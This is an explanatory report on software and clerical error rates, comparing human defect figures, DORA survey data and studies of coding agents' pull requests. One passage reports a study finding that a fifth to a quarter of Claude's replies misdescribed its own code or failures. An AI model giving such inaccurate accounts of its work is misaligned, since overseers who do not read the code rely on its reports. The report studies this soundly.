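The range that programmers quote most often comes from Steve McConnell's handbook *Code Complete*. The 2004 edition, as reproduced in yegor256's lecture slides *Defects Density*, gives an industry average of about 1 to 25 errors per thousand lines of delivered software. *Bugs per lines of code*, a blog post for testers, was still quoting McConnell's average as 15 to 50 in 2007, apparently from the first edition.

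According to McConnell's book, Microsoft's own testing also found 10 to 20 defects per thousand lines of code, and its released products had 0.5 per thousand. Both figures come from "Moore 1992", so they are more than thirty years old.

Jones prefers to measure defect removal efficiency, the share of all defects that a team finds before release. The best teams reach 95% or more. Bird calculates in *Bugs and Numbers* that such a team would still deliver a 50,000-line system with about 125 bugs, or 2.5 per thousand lines. Only two of Jones's 13,000 projects had no reported defects in the first year after release.

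Coverity, a product of the software company Synopsys, counts defects by static analysis, which means it reads code without running it and flags patterns that usually cause trouble, such as writing past the end of a block of memory. Synopsys' *Coverity Scan Report Finds Open Source Software Quality Outpaces Proprietary Code* (2014) reports that in 2013 Coverity found 0.59 defects per thousand lines in open-source C and C++ projects and 0.72 in proprietary ones. Synopsys' *2014 Coverity Scan Report* (2015) gives an open-source figure of 0.61 a year later, across three groups of languages.

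These defect densities have the clearest origin of any, because one tool applied the same rules to all the code. But the tool can't detect errors such as a program charging the wrong tax rate. The open-source projects had also signed up for the scans and were fixing the defects they found, nearly 50,000 in 2013 alone, so a low density partly reflects those fixes. Synopsys also called a density of 1.0 the accepted industry standard for good software, but didn't say who had accepted it.

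The lowest figure is for the space shuttle's flight software. *They Write the Right Stuff*, a magazine article by Charles Fishman, reported that the last three versions, each 420,000 lines long, had one error apiece, and that the last eleven had 17 in total. Fishman wrote that a commercial program of similar complexity would have 5,000. The article also calls the software "bug-free", although it reports these errors.

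There is better evidence for the space shuttle software team's process than for how many faults its software had. The National Research Council's *Statistical Software Engineering* (1996) describes a database of every fault anyone recognised at any stage, including those inspectors caught before the software was built, so the team could at least count the faults it found. But Orr (2015) reviewed the shuttle programme's records and listed faults that were present in the same software during flights and could have killed the crew.

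### Failures after release

DORA, a research programme that Google acquired in 2018, surveyed software organisations from 2014 to 2025, and its reports made change failure rate a standard measure. In DORA's *Survey Questions*, respondents estimate "approximately what percentage" of changes or releases to the main application they work on degrade the service and then need a remedy, such as an urgent fix or a return to the previous version.

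DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) surveyed nearly 5,000 people. According to *What are the 2025 benchmarks for the key DORA metrics?*, from the newsletter Research-Driven Engineering Leadership, 8.5% of teams reported a change failure rate of 2% or less, 26% reported a rate between 8% and 16%, and 39.5% reported a rate above 16%. The median team is therefore in the 8–16% band, so between about one in twelve and one in six of its releases go wrong.

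These survey answers are impressions, and the people giving them may never have looked at a log. The rate also depends on how many changes a team puts into each release. If each change has a 1% chance of causing a failure, a team that releases changes one at a time will have a change failure rate of 1%, while an equally careful team that releases twenty at a time will have a rate of about 18% (1 − 0.99²⁰). Teams that release monthly report more failures than teams that release more often, and batch size may explain some of the difference.

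DORA has since added a rework rate, the share of a team's releases that were unplanned and made only to fix a bug. According to the analyst firm RedMonk (2025), DORA added it because change failure rate was an outlier among its original measures. In 2025, 7.3% of teams reported a rework rate below 2%, and 26.1% reported one between 8% and 16%. Rework rate comes closer to counting repairs, though it still relies on what respondents remember.

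DORA announced in September 2026 that it would run no survey this year (Circei, 2026, *DORA Is Pausing the Survey*), so no newer figures are coming. Its self-assessment tool uses the 2025 benchmarks (Harvey, 2026, *Quick Check updates*). Sellers of measurement software, such as LinearB (2026), publish their own failure and rework rates, but Circei, who runs such a company, advises readers to discount vendors' claims, including Circei's own. The 2025 survey may also have been the last large one to describe mostly human work, since 61% of the developers surveyed had never interacted with an AI agent (interview by Coelho, 2026, *Anthropic Scion, Google Leaving DORA, and more with Jennifer Riggins*).

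### Statistics that nobody checked

Laurent Bossavit wrote *The Leprechauns of Software Engineering*, a book about the folklore of programming, after he began to doubt claims he had long accepted, as he recounts in Model View Culture's *The Making of Myths*. One was that a defect costs exponentially more to fix the later a team finds it. Many articles support this with a chart credited to the "IBM Systems Sciences Institute", in which a bug found at the requirements stage costs a hundredth as much as one found during implementation. Bossavit searched exhaustively for the study, which doesn't exist, according to the newsletter Computer Things.

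Another chart changed its meaning as people copied it. Bossavit's *Diseased disciplines* compares two versions. The original showed the cost of fixing defects after release, grouped by the activity that introduced them. Later copies grouped the costs by the phase in which the defects were found, so they showed the cost of finding defects late instead.

Several of the figures for human error given so far are weak by Bossavit's test, though none is fictitious in that way. McConnell's ranges are handbook summaries that circulate in two versions, and the people who repeat them seldom say what the original projects were. The 1.0 "standard" is a sentence in a press release. The PSP totals and the Coverity densities are the strongest, because a reader can tell who or what did the counting and by which rule.

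Bossavit also criticized the "10x" programmer claim, that programmers with the same experience differ tenfold in productivity and quality. It goes back to a 1968 experiment with twelve programmers, designed to compare two ways of debugging. McConnell answered the criticism in Construx's *Origins of 10X* by reviewing the studies behind the claim, and it seems unlikely that all of them mistook a small difference for a large one. But the argument is mainly about productivity, and the time someone takes to finish a program isn't an error rate. One person's results also vary from task to task, so the gap between the best and worst scores on a single task exaggerates the lasting differences between people.

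The figures on errors compare projects and teams. Jones's litigated projects had at least three and a half times as many defects per function point as the best ones. In the DORA survey, teams in the worst group failed at least eight times as often as teams in the best. Individual developers surely differ too, but these figures also reflect differences in deadlines, tools, testing and the difficulty of the work.

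### One change of a thousand lines

Defect density is measured per thousand lines, so the expected number of defects in a 1,000-line change to a billing program equals the density. Jones's figures are per function point, and the table converts them at fifty lines of code per function point, the ratio implied by Bird's calculation.

| Published figure | Defects counted | Expected in 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|
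| Jones, projects in litigation | All mistakes, including requirements and documents, before removal | 140 |
| Jones, US average | The same | 100 |
| Jones, US average, code only | Coding mistakes before removal | 35 |
| McConnell, older range | Errors in delivered software | 15–50 |
| McConnell, 2004 range | Errors in delivered software | 1–25 |
| Microsoft, in-house testing | Defects that testers found | 10–20 |
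| Bird, best teams | Defects left at delivery | 2.5 |
| Coverity, open source, 2013 | Patterns that a scanner flagged | 0.59 |
| Microsoft, released product | Defects in released software | 0.5 |
| Space shuttle | Errors in a finished version | 0.0024 |

The top and bottom rows differ by a factor of nearly 60,000. This is partly because some rows count the mistakes people made, while others count only those left in the finished software. But the figures for finished software alone run from 0.0024 to 50, a factor of 21,000. At the shuttle's rate, a team could expect one error in about 420 changes of this size.

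The shuttle row also makes the error rate in new code look too low. Each version combined code written over fifteen years, and some of the original lines had never changed. The published rate divides one error by all 420,000 lines, including old code that had already flown. If a version contained a hypothetical 10,000 new lines, one error among them would mean 0.1 per thousand, about forty times the published rate.

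Suppose a coding agent writes the billing change and leaves five defects in it. Its seller could cite the top of McConnell's older range to claim that the agent makes a tenth as many errors as the industry, while a critic could cite Microsoft's figure to claim that it does ten times worse than Microsoft did in 1992.

### Why the counts lie so far apart

Defect density depends heavily on when defects are counted. Microsoft's fell by a factor of twenty to forty between in-house testing and release. *Quality Is Free* reports that even when developers follow the PSP, with its rigorous reviews, nearly a quarter of all the defects they will detect are still in the program when they start testing its individual parts. A figure for "errors per thousand lines" that doesn't give the stage could describe a first draft or a finished product.

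The number of faults a team reports also depends on how hard it looks for them. About 275 people supported the shuttle software, which needed another 1.4 million lines of code to build, test and simulate it. After delivery, NASA spent six to nine months checking each version before it flew, and when anyone found a fault, the team searched the rest of the code for similar ones. Hardly any billing program is checked this thoroughly. A count can also be low because nobody looked hard, so a careless team can report the same number as an excellent one.

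The number of defects reported in a program also depends on how much people use it. In a 2021 mailing-list thread, *Analysis of some Work Breakdown Structure projects*, the software researcher Derek Jones objected that defects per thousand lines is meaningless without data on use, because a program with no users has no reported defects and one with millions of users may have lots. Another participant recalled evidence that many hidden defects appear only once in tens of thousands of hours of use.

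Severity and definition are harder to separate. A simple count gives a misspelt label the same weight as a fault that could kill a shuttle crew. DORA asks only about changes that degrade the service, while Jones counts errors in the documents. The choice of what to count can reverse a ranking. Synopsys' *Coverity Scan Open Source Report Shows Commercial Code Is More Compliant* (2015) found that open-source code had a lower defect density than commercial code in Coverity's 2014 scans, but commercial code complied better with two widely used lists of security weaknesses.

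Defect rates also depend on the kind of system, because flight software and a company's internal website differ in what they must do, how often they change and how serious a failure would be. Even within one program, defects are concentrated in a few places. Studies over many years have found that about 80% of defects come from 20% of a program's modules, and that about half the modules have none. Average defect density is therefore a poor predictor of the number of defects in any particular change, no matter who writes it.

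### What a baseline would have to settle first

To compare a coding agent's defect rate with that of human developers, an evaluator must first choose the people, the kind of system and the size of the change. The evaluator must also define a defect, set a severity threshold, and decide who will look for defects, with which tools and for how long after release. Defects should be counted per change or per release rather than per line, because an agent that writes more lines for the same feature would lower its defect density just by being wordy. The changes or releases compared must be of similar size and difficulty.

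The PSP logs meet more of these conditions than any other source of density figures, because the people are known, the procedure is fixed and everyone uses the same definition of a defect. But the logs record mistakes that people made privately while writing exercises and mostly went on to correct. An agent may also make several mistakes before reaching a correct result, and a buyer mostly cares about the faults that remain.

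Change failure rate comes closest to a usable human baseline. It is the share of releases that cause a failure someone has to repair, and a company can apply the same rule to releases written by developers and by agents. The rate would describe the developer or agent together with the reviewers and tests around them, which is how either would normally work. DORA's published 8–16% band is far too rough to serve as the baseline, because it mixes estimates from thousands of teams with different systems and release habits. A company could get a better baseline than any published figure by applying the definition to its own releases for several months before bringing in agents, recording the size of each release and whether it failed.

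## How do coding agents compare with developers when both are measured the same way?

Researchers have tracked changes made by coding agents and by people in the same projects, and counted how many later had to be undone or repaired. Most start from AIDev, a public dataset of pull requests from GitHub, the site where most open-source projects keep their code. A pull request is a proposed change that a project's maintainers can merge (accept) or close. AIDev contains nearly a million pull requests from five coding agents (OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Anthropic's Claude Code) and a much smaller sample from people.

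Two studies from September 2026 used AIDev to compare agents with people between December 2024 and July 2025. The companies behind these agents have since released much stronger ones, so the results describe early agents. The error rates for human developers differ greatly between the two studies. Codex does better than people in one study, but in the other its code needs repair more often than that of any other agent with a reasonable sample.

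### Three human error rates from one dataset

Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, compared how often reverts followed merged changes, using 33,596 pull requests by agents and 4,027 by humans from 810 repositories where agents also worked. For each merged change, Kraishan found the file it altered most and searched the next 90 days of edits to that file for messages announcing a revert. Such a message followed 11.5% of the human changes, 6.1% of Codex's and 14.5% of Devin's. The rates for Copilot (12.5%), Cursor (11.4%) and Claude Code (10.5%) were too close to the human rate to distinguish from it.

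In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) looked for repairs to human and agent changes in repositories with at least 500 stars (GitHub's measure of popularity). They first used a loose rule, counting a later pull request as a candidate repair if it was labelled as a fix, was merged into the same repository within 30 days and edited at least one of the same files, ignoring files such as change logs that nearly every change touches. Candidate repairs followed 14.7% of human changes and 20.9% of agent changes.

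They then checked whether each candidate repaired something the earlier change had introduced. Two of the researchers labelled 50 pairs of pull requests by hand and agreed on 45. They used those 45 to develop instructions for an AI model, Claude Opus 4.8, to classify the other 4,716 pairs. One of them rechecked 60 of the repairs the model had confirmed and found that 54 were correct. In total, 95 of 4,063 human changes (2.34%) and 74 of 2,012 agent changes (3.68%) had a verified repair. In the 218 repositories that had both kinds of change, the odds of a repair were 1.62 times as high for agent changes (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39), so the true odds could be only slightly higher for agents or more than double.

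| What counts as a failure | Window | Human changes | Agent changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A later fix that edits any of the same files | 30 days | 14.7% | 20.9% |
| A revert message on the file the change altered most | 90 days | 11.5% | 6.1% (Codex) to 14.5% (Devin) |
| A later fix that repairs this particular change | 30 days | 2.34% | 3.68% |

So the human "error rate" is one in seven, one in nine or one in forty-three.

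Suppose a developer merges a correct change to a file. A week later a colleague fixes an old, unrelated bug in the same file, and in the second month someone reverts a third person's change to it. The developer did nothing wrong, but the change counts as a failure in both the 14.7% and 11.5% figures, though not in the 2.34% figure.

Kraishan's method, as described, doesn't check which change a revert undid. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues' check ruled out about five in six candidates, which gives some idea of how much a same-file rule can overcount. Kraishan notes that the revert rule also misses bad code that developers rewrite without reverting. The longer window probably matters less. Half of the repairs that appeared within 30 days came in the first week, so tripling the window would be unlikely to increase the count fivefold.

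### Why Codex looks both better and worse than its rivals

Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found a verified repair after 5.5% of Codex's 2,049 merged changes, compared with 3.7% for Devin and 3.5% for Copilot. Cursor's rate was 5.2%, but this represents only eight of 153 changes. These figures cover a longer period than the human sample, and the researchers warn against comparing them with the human rate of 2.34%. The agents' rates can still be compared with one another, and Codex's is the highest.

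Codex's changes may have had a low revert rate and a high repair rate because teams usually patch a small fault in a useful feature and revert when they want the whole change gone. Codex opened 59% of the pull requests that repaired its own work, so patching may have taken the team little effort.

The Codex and human changes also come from partly different projects. Kraishan's 6.1% covers 17,756 merged Codex changes, but the 810 repositories that supplied the human sample had only 9,750 agent pull requests of any kind. At least 8,000 of the Codex changes, or 45%, must come from projects with no human changes in the comparison. If people in those projects rarely revert anything, or don't write "revert" when they do, Codex gets a low rate whatever the quality of its code.

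People also choose which tasks to give an agent. Pham and Ghaleb (2026), in *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment*, found that documentation and tests were the third and fourth most common kinds of agent pull request in AIDev, at 12% and 7%. In the human sample, the third and fourth most common were routine chores and changes to how the software is built. A mistake in documentation is unlikely to bring down a service. Kraishan acknowledges that users may give agents bounded, well-specified tasks, and that the data can't separate the effect of task choice from the effect of code quality.

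### Who repairs what, and who counts as human

The comparison of repairs within the same repositories is the better designed of the two, but it may be tilted against agents. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues looked for repairs only in the two groups of pull requests they were comparing. The agent group is large, but the human group has only 5,044 merged pull requests, a small part of what people did in those projects. By comparison, in 489 popular Python projects, Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, found about 211,000 closed pull requests that the five agents had not written.

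If most human pull requests are missing, so are most human repairs, which lowers the measured repair rate more for human changes than for agents' changes. People made 89% of the verified repairs to human changes but only 27% of those to agents' changes, since agents mostly repaired their own. If the sample included half of the repairs that people made, counting the rest would raise the human rate to about 4.4% and the agent rate to about 4.7%, closing most of the gap. If it included only a third, agents would have the lower rate. This is a rough calculation, and nobody knows the true share, but the 1.62 isn't a settled measure of how much worse the agents were.

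The label "human" is also getting less reliable. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe, 2026) examined 349,156 pull requests for infrastructure as code, opened between January 2025 and May 2026. Infrastructure as code means files that specify a company's servers, networks and access rights so that a program can set them up. About a third of the pull requests that looked human came from simple bots, such as those that update software components. Of the remaining pull requests that looked human, 12.3% contained traces of a coding agent, such as a footer reading "Generated with Claude Code". Most of these had been submitted from a developer's account.

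Such hidden agent work can hardly have affected the AIDev comparisons, because before May 2025 agents opened fewer than 100 of these infrastructure pull requests a month. By May 2026 they opened 8,057 a month, nearly a quarter of the total. A researcher who builds a human baseline from 2026 data without searching for these traces will include agent work in it.

Pull requests labeled "agent" may also include a developer's work. Farrag (2026) points out in *Reviewing Beyond the Change* that many of them come from the account of a developer who often works in the repository. That developer probably chose the task, and may have read and corrected the result before submitting it. In those cases, the comparison is between people working with an agent and people who may or may not be using one.

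Farrag's own measurements, which run to September 2026, track how often reviewers have to point a contributor to existing code elsewhere in the project, a possible sign that an agent doesn't know the surrounding code. Reviewers did this in 6.5% of 92,042 comments on agent pull requests, and more often in larger repositories. Human pull requests showed a similar pattern, and the data did not establish a robust difference between the two.

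### Tracing bugs back to their source

Mazloomzadeh and colleagues used a different method. They searched for edits whose messages contained words like "bug", "crash" or "fix", then used the repository's history to find which earlier edit had introduced the lines being fixed. They compared 2,275 merged agent pull requests with 2,275 merged human ones from the same Python projects, collected up to November 2025. They divided each project's time with agents into four equal parts, and in all four, a smaller share of the agents' changes than of the human ones had introduced a bug. The difference was statistically significant only in the last part, and even there it was negligible.

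This method also makes mistakes, because it attributes a fault to whoever last changed the faulty lines, even if they only reformatted them. But it uses the project's whole history, so it doesn't miss human repairs the way a small sample does.

Pham and Ghaleb counted how often a later change removed functions and classes that a pull request had added. Later changes removed 7.33% of the agents' additions, typically after 3 days, and 4.10% of the human ones, typically after 34 days. Early removal may mean that the code was bad, or that a user was trying things out with an agent, where attempts are easy to discard. Pham and Ghaleb also suggest that documentation and tests change quickly anyway, which could explain some of the removals.

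Across these studies, the early agents look roughly comparable with developers on the tasks they were given. Their failure rate ranged from about half the human rate to nearly twice it, depending on the measure and the agent. None of the studies gave agents and developers the same tasks.

### What maintainers accept

Researchers often report merge rates because they are easy to count. In the AIDev dataset, Pham and Ghaleb found that projects merged 76.8% of agent pull requests and 82.8% of human ones. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues adjusted for differences between projects and estimated the chance of a merge at 84% for Claude Code, 74% for Codex, 64% for Cursor, 60% for Copilot and 43% for Devin. Projects in the same study merged about 85% of human pull requests.

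The infrastructure study has the most recent figures and shows how a merge rate can mislead. Agent pull requests submitted from developers' accounts were merged 87.4% of the time, compared with 78.9% for human pull requests. But when Barrak and colleagues compared pull requests within the same repository, adjusting for size and date, the merge rate for these agent pull requests was 4.0 percentage points lower than for human ones. Developers had mostly used agents in projects with high merge rates, where 86.2% of human pull requests were merged, compared with 75.6% elsewhere.

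Projects also merged Copilot's changes more often when a developer submitted them (86.6%) than when Copilot's own account did (70.3%). Developers may have filtered out the bad changes first, or reviewers may be more sceptical of a machine's account. The data can't distinguish between these explanations.

A pull request closed without merging isn't necessarily bad. Barrak and colleagues estimated that 28.7% of the unmerged human pull requests were never meant to be merged, for instance because the developer was only testing something. Explicit rejection by a maintainer explained at most 6.4% of the closures in any group. Merge rates therefore partly reflect how projects handle proposals and are a weak measure of how often the code is wrong.

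In 2026, METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do, compared agents' patches with human patches from the same benchmark, SWE-bench Verified. In this benchmark, AI systems must fix real reported bugs, and automatic tests mark the results. METR asked maintainers of some of the projects whether they would merge agents' patches that had passed the tests, along with the original human patches, which the projects had accepted years before. The maintainers would have merged only 68% of the human patches. After adjusting for that rate, METR found that they would have rejected about half of the agents' patches.

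This is a rare case of the same judges applying the same question to both agents' and developers' work. Test results greatly overstated the quality of the agents' work. But accepted human patches also scored below 100%, so measuring the agents against a perfect score would overstate their shortfall. The agents, which dated from 2024 and 2025, also had no chance to revise their work after a reviewer's comments, as developers normally would.

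### Code that a scanner dislikes

Static analysis, the method behind Coverity's defect counts, finds defects without waiting for software to fail. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025) applied it to 285,249 Python functions that people had published on GitHub and to versions that three AI models wrote from the same descriptions, so both sides had the same task. The study counted a function as defective if Pylint, a common checking tool, reported at least one problem with its style and documentation rules switched off.

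By that definition, 55.47% of the human functions were defective, compared with 38.75% of ChatGPT's, 60.96% of DeepSeek-Coder's and 62.48% of Qwen-Coder's. In Java, where the study used a different tool, the defect rate was 34.29% for the human functions and ranged from 27.23% to 69.92% for the models.

About 47% of the issues Pylint flagged in the human code came from a single rule against using parts of a program whose names begin with an underscore. Programmers use the underscore to mark those parts as internal, but experienced ones often use them anyway on purpose, so the human total does not mean that most published Python functions are broken. Without that rule, it falls from 429,247 issues to about 227,000, much closer to ChatGPT's 185,110.

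*What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo, 2026), an extended version of the same study, gives the average length of the human functions as 12.76 lines. That works out at about 118 issues per thousand lines, some 200 times the density that Coverity found in open-source C and C++ projects. The languages differ, but most of the gap must come from what each tool is designed to report.

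Counting per function also favours the AI models, because their functions were about half as long. Improta and colleagues think the models left out things the human versions had, such as handling of errors and unusual cases. A function that ignores an unusual case gives the scanner less code to flag, but it may fail when that case comes up.

The models mostly did worse on security. A scanner found possible vulnerabilities in 5.6% of the human Python functions and 8.0% of ChatGPT's. For Java, the figures were 3.0% and 8.2%. The extended study added C, where serious memory faults were more common in the human code. But the models were old or small by the time of publication, and the ChatGPT version dates from April 2023.

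Improta and colleagues ran a demonstration with Claude Opus 4.8, a 2026 model, on 600 tasks. Scanners flagged defects in about two thirds of its answers and security problems in about a third. The tasks came from a collection of functions chosen because they tend to set off the scanners, so the rates on ordinary code would probably be lower.

Field data on security is more favourable to agents. Kraishan searched the lines added in pull requests for risky patterns, such as passwords written into the code, and found at least one in 2.9% of agent pull requests and 4.6% of human ones. Claude Code was the exception at 9.5%, but its typical pull request changed 495 lines, compared with 52 for a human one, so each had far more lines that could match a pattern. One pattern was at first so broad that it inflated the count for its category about 150-fold, until a check caught the error. Rates like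 these depend on dozens of choices about what each pattern should match.

The best-matched comparison of newer agents is again in infrastructure code. Barrak and colleagues paired each agent pull request with the human one closest in time from the same repository, and checked both for six configuration choices that tend to waste computing resources or make a system hard to maintain. Across 2,645 pairs, 10.4% of agent changes and 10.3% of human changes introduced at least one of these choices. Only the agent's change did so in 179 pairs, and only the human's in 176. The agents' changes were much larger, so their rate per directory touched was slightly lower.

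The near-equality is quite convincing for those six choices, but it doesn't extend to whether the configuration worked or whether it gave somebody access they shouldn't have had.

### Errors fixed before anyone else sees them

All these comparisons start after somebody has submitted the code. *Between the Commits* (Leith, 2026) examines the earlier stage, using the complete record of a 21,000-line Python tool. Claude wrote all the code and tests over several weeks on one user's instructions. The record includes 210 commits (saved sets of changes) and the transcripts of Claude's sessions, so Leith could see mistakes that Claude had made and corrected before committing the code.

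Leith searched the transcripts for places where a test failed, Claude edited something and the test then passed. After excluding cases where Claude had broken working code on purpose to check that a test would fail, Leith found real errors in 15 of 105 rounds of code writing (14.3%). Eight were in the tests themselves and four were in the tool's own code. In the other three, a correct change had made an existing test out of date.

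A critic could quote the 14.3% as Claude's error rate, and a seller could quote the 3.8% that affected the tool's own code, but both figures count only errors that Claude's own tests caught. Neither can be compared with a human rate, because Leith knows of no comparable figure for developers. The usual measures start once code has been committed, so they miss the false starts developers make before then.

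Humphrey's logs of programmers' errors come closest to a comparable measure for developers, but they give errors per hour and per program, while Leith counts rounds of writing. An hour of an agent's work also isn't comparable to an hour of a person's. A fair comparison would need developers to let someone record every test they run while they work. This would be technically simple, but many developers would presumably object strongly.

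In Leith's one comparison with human projects, 10% to 14% of the commits in Claude's project were reactions to something going wrong, compared with a median of 20% across 7,557 GitHub projects. But the tool was a few weeks old and had only one known user to report bugs.

Leith also checked what Claude told its user in the transcripts against the code and the project's records. Simple factual statements were right 94% of the time, and explanations of why something had failed were right 89% of the time. Between a fifth and a quarter of Claude's replies contained at least one inaccuracy. These errors matter for supervision because a person who doesn't read the code relies on the agent's account of it. Developers also give colleagues wrong explanations of bugs, but Leith cites no study that has checked their explanations in the same way.

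## What error rates are known for clerical and operations work?

Leith knew of no count of the mistakes that developers make and correct before anyone else sees their code. For some other kinds of work, people have been counting or estimating such mistakes since the 1960s. Much of this work came from nuclear power, where engineers calculate the risk of an accident from the failure rates of pumps and valves and also need an error rate for the operators. The field that estimates operators' error rates is called human reliability analysis.

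The field's basic measure is the human error probability, the number of errors divided by the number of opportunities for error on a defined task. If clerks type 20,000 values from paper forms and get 60 wrong, the probability is 0.003, or 0.3%. The calculation requires a count of the opportunities. Each value on a form is one opportunity, but a task like "deal with this customer's complaint" has no clear number of them.

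### Three ways to estimate the probability

The best-known method is the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP). Alan Swain and colleagues developed it while studying the assembly of nuclear weapons, and in 1983 Swain and Henry Guttmann set it out in full in Sandia National Laboratories' *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications*. An analyst breaks a task into small steps, such as reading a gauge or following one line of a procedure, and looks up each step's error probability in the handbook's tables.

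The analyst then adjusts the error probability for the working conditions. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) reproduces some of the handbook's multipliers. Moderately high stress multiplies a skilled worker's error probability by 2 on a step-by-step task and by 5 on a task that needs diagnosis and decisions. For someone with less than six months' experience, the multipliers are 4 and 10. Very low stress also doubles the probability, presumably because bored people stop paying attention.

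Finally, the analyst draws the steps as an event tree, which forks into success and failure at each step. As an invented example, suppose a clerk has to open the right account and type in a new number, and has a 0.003 chance of getting each step wrong. The chance of an error is 0.003 + 0.997 × 0.003, or about 0.006. If a supervisor checks the work and misses one error in ten, the chance that an error remains is about 0.0006.

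But a supervisor who trusts the clerk may check less carefully. THERP allows for this with five levels of dependence, from none to complete. At the second-highest level, the supervisor's chance of missing the error rises from 0.1 to (1 + 0.1) ÷ 2, or 0.55. The chance that an error is made and missed is then 0.0033, more than five times the chance with an independent check.

The Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART), which the ergonomist Jeremy Williams published in the 1980s, is quicker. The analyst matches the whole task to one of nine general types, each with a nominal error probability, and selects the relevant conditions from a list of 38 that make errors more likely. Each condition has a maximum effect, and the analyst judges what proportion of that effect applies, from 0 to 1. The multiplier for each condition is (maximum effect − 1) × proportion + 1, and the analyst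 multiplies the nominal probability by all the multipliers.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published a third method, SPAR-H, in 2005. Its starting error probabilities are 0.01 for the thinking in a task ("diagnosis") and 0.001 for carrying it out ("action"). The analyst rates eight factors for each part, multiplies the starting probability by the resulting multipliers, and adds the two results. According to Boring and Blackman, of Idaho National Laboratory, most factors have levels for normal, degraded and severely degraded performance. Further steps raise the estimate if an earlier error makes this one more likely, and prevent implausibly low estimates.

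### A customer record changed in a hurry

Suppose a call-centre clerk has 60 seconds to change a customer's address. Diagnosis here means finding the right record and confirming that it belongs to the caller, and action means typing the address. *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance* (Whaley, Kelly and colleagues, 2011) advises analysts to set aside enough time for the action first, including a small margin, and leave the rest for diagnosis. If typing needs 25 seconds, including the margin, 35 are left. If diagnosis takes all 35, the time is "barely adequate", which multiplies the error probability by 10.

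| Factor | The clerk's situation | Finding the record | Typing the address |
|---|---|---|---|
| Available time | No time to spare for finding, a small margin for typing | ×10 | ×1 |
| Stress | An ordinary busy shift | ×1 | ×1 |
| Complexity | One customer, one change | ×1 | ×1 |
| Experience and training | A year in the job | ×1 | ×1 |
| Procedures | Clear written steps | ×1 | ×1 |
| Ergonomics | An adequate screen | ×1 | ×1 |
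| Fitness for duty | Rested and well | ×1 | ×1 |
| Work processes | Normal supervision | ×1 | ×1 |
| Starting probability | | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Result | | 0.1 | 0.001 |

The total error probability is 0.101, or about one wrong change in ten. If the clerk had a few more seconds, the analyst would rate the time as normal and the total would fall to 0.011. If the analyst instead kept the original time rating and also rated stress as high because the clerk feels rushed, the total would double from 0.101 to 0.202. Whaley and colleagues warn against counting one influence twice in this way.

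HEART gives a similar answer if the analyst classes the job as routine, fast and low-skilled, which sets the nominal error probability at 0.02. A shortage of time to catch errors has a maximum effect of 11, and applying a fifth of it gives a multiplier of (11 − 1) × 0.2 + 1 = 3. Little independent checking has a maximum effect of 3, and applying half of it gives a multiplier of 2. The result is 0.02 × 3 × 2 = 0.12. If the analyst instead classes the job as a completely familiar task performed by a highly motivated expert, the nominal probability is 0.0004 and the same multipliers give 0.0024, fifty times lower.

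Analysts reach these figures by judging the clerk's situation and applying tables and multipliers that are themselves based heavily on expert judgement. SPAR-H's 0.001 is firmer because it comes from error rates for simple actions such as pressing a button or turning a dial. A newer NRC report of human error data separates expert judgement from data on real operations, simulators and experiments, so readers can tell which kind supports a figure.

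Engineers tend to trust HEART more for comparing two ways of doing a job than for estimating the probability of an error. The same caution seems right when applying SPAR-H to office work, because it was designed for emergencies in nuclear plants. An error rate of one in ten, for example, seems implausible for addressing bills, since customers would soon complain.

### Copying data

Clinical researchers have measured clerical errors directly, because wrong values can spoil a trial. *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research* (Garza, Williams and colleagues, 2023) pooled error rates from papers published between 1978 and 2008. The rate is the number of errors divided by the number of values inspected, which is a human error probability. When one person typed values from a structured form, 0.29% were wrong. When two people typed the same form separately and a third resolved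 the differences, the rate was 0.14%. When people picked the values out of patients' medical records, the rate was 6.57%.

Someone typing in data from a form copies the number in the box labelled "weight", but someone picking data out of a medical record may find three weights from different days, one of them in pounds, and have to decide which one the researchers wanted. *Evaluating Data Abstraction Assistant, a novel software application for data abstraction* cites an error rate of about 30% for one person extracting data from journal articles, whatever their experience, though that study counted any small discrepancy as an error.

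The average for medical records covers studies with error rates from 0.7% to 27.84%. *Text data extraction for a prospective, research-focused data mart*, a separate project, reports only 6 errors in 1,100 values (0.5%) from a manual review of lung-test records with double entry. Five were typing mistakes. The reviewer knew this kind of test well, and the values were numbers in a regular layout.

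Garza and colleagues warn that differences in counting alone can change a rate by a factor of two or more. One study may count a date as wrong if it is a day out, while another allows several days. Few of the papers reported controlled comparisons, and researchers who found high error rates may not have published them. The reviewers' own readings also varied. When one of them extracted the data from a tenth of the papers again, at least a year later, agreement with the first reading was 86% for the error rate.

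The choice of opportunity matters even more than the counting rules. *Development of a data collection and management system in West Africa* reports the errors that double entry caught at four research sites. At the best site, 212 of 1.43 million values were wrong (0.015%). At the worst, 22,479 of 1.06 million were wrong (2.12%), a rate about 140 times as high. But the share of people in the study with at least one wrong value was 7.85% at the best site and 44.23% at the worst, which is less than six times as high. A seller could describe the best site's typing as 99.985% accurate even though about one person in thirteen there had at least one wrong value.

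### Building spreadsheets

Raymond Panko, a professor at the University of Hawaii, has collected studies of spreadsheet errors for decades. In 14 laboratory studies, 967 people built spreadsheets alone and got 3.9% of the cells wrong. This is within the 1% to 5% that Panko gives for simple but nontrivial mental work, including writing and calculating. It is slightly above the error rate in four large collections of company code, where inspectors found 1.9% to 3.7% of lines wrong.

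Small error rates add up when cells depend on one another. If a result relies on a chain of 100 cells, each with an independent 3.9% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.961¹⁰⁰, or 98%. Even at 1% per cell, it is 63%. Panko also lists 85 working spreadsheets that auditors and other inspectors examined closely, and 94% of them contained errors.

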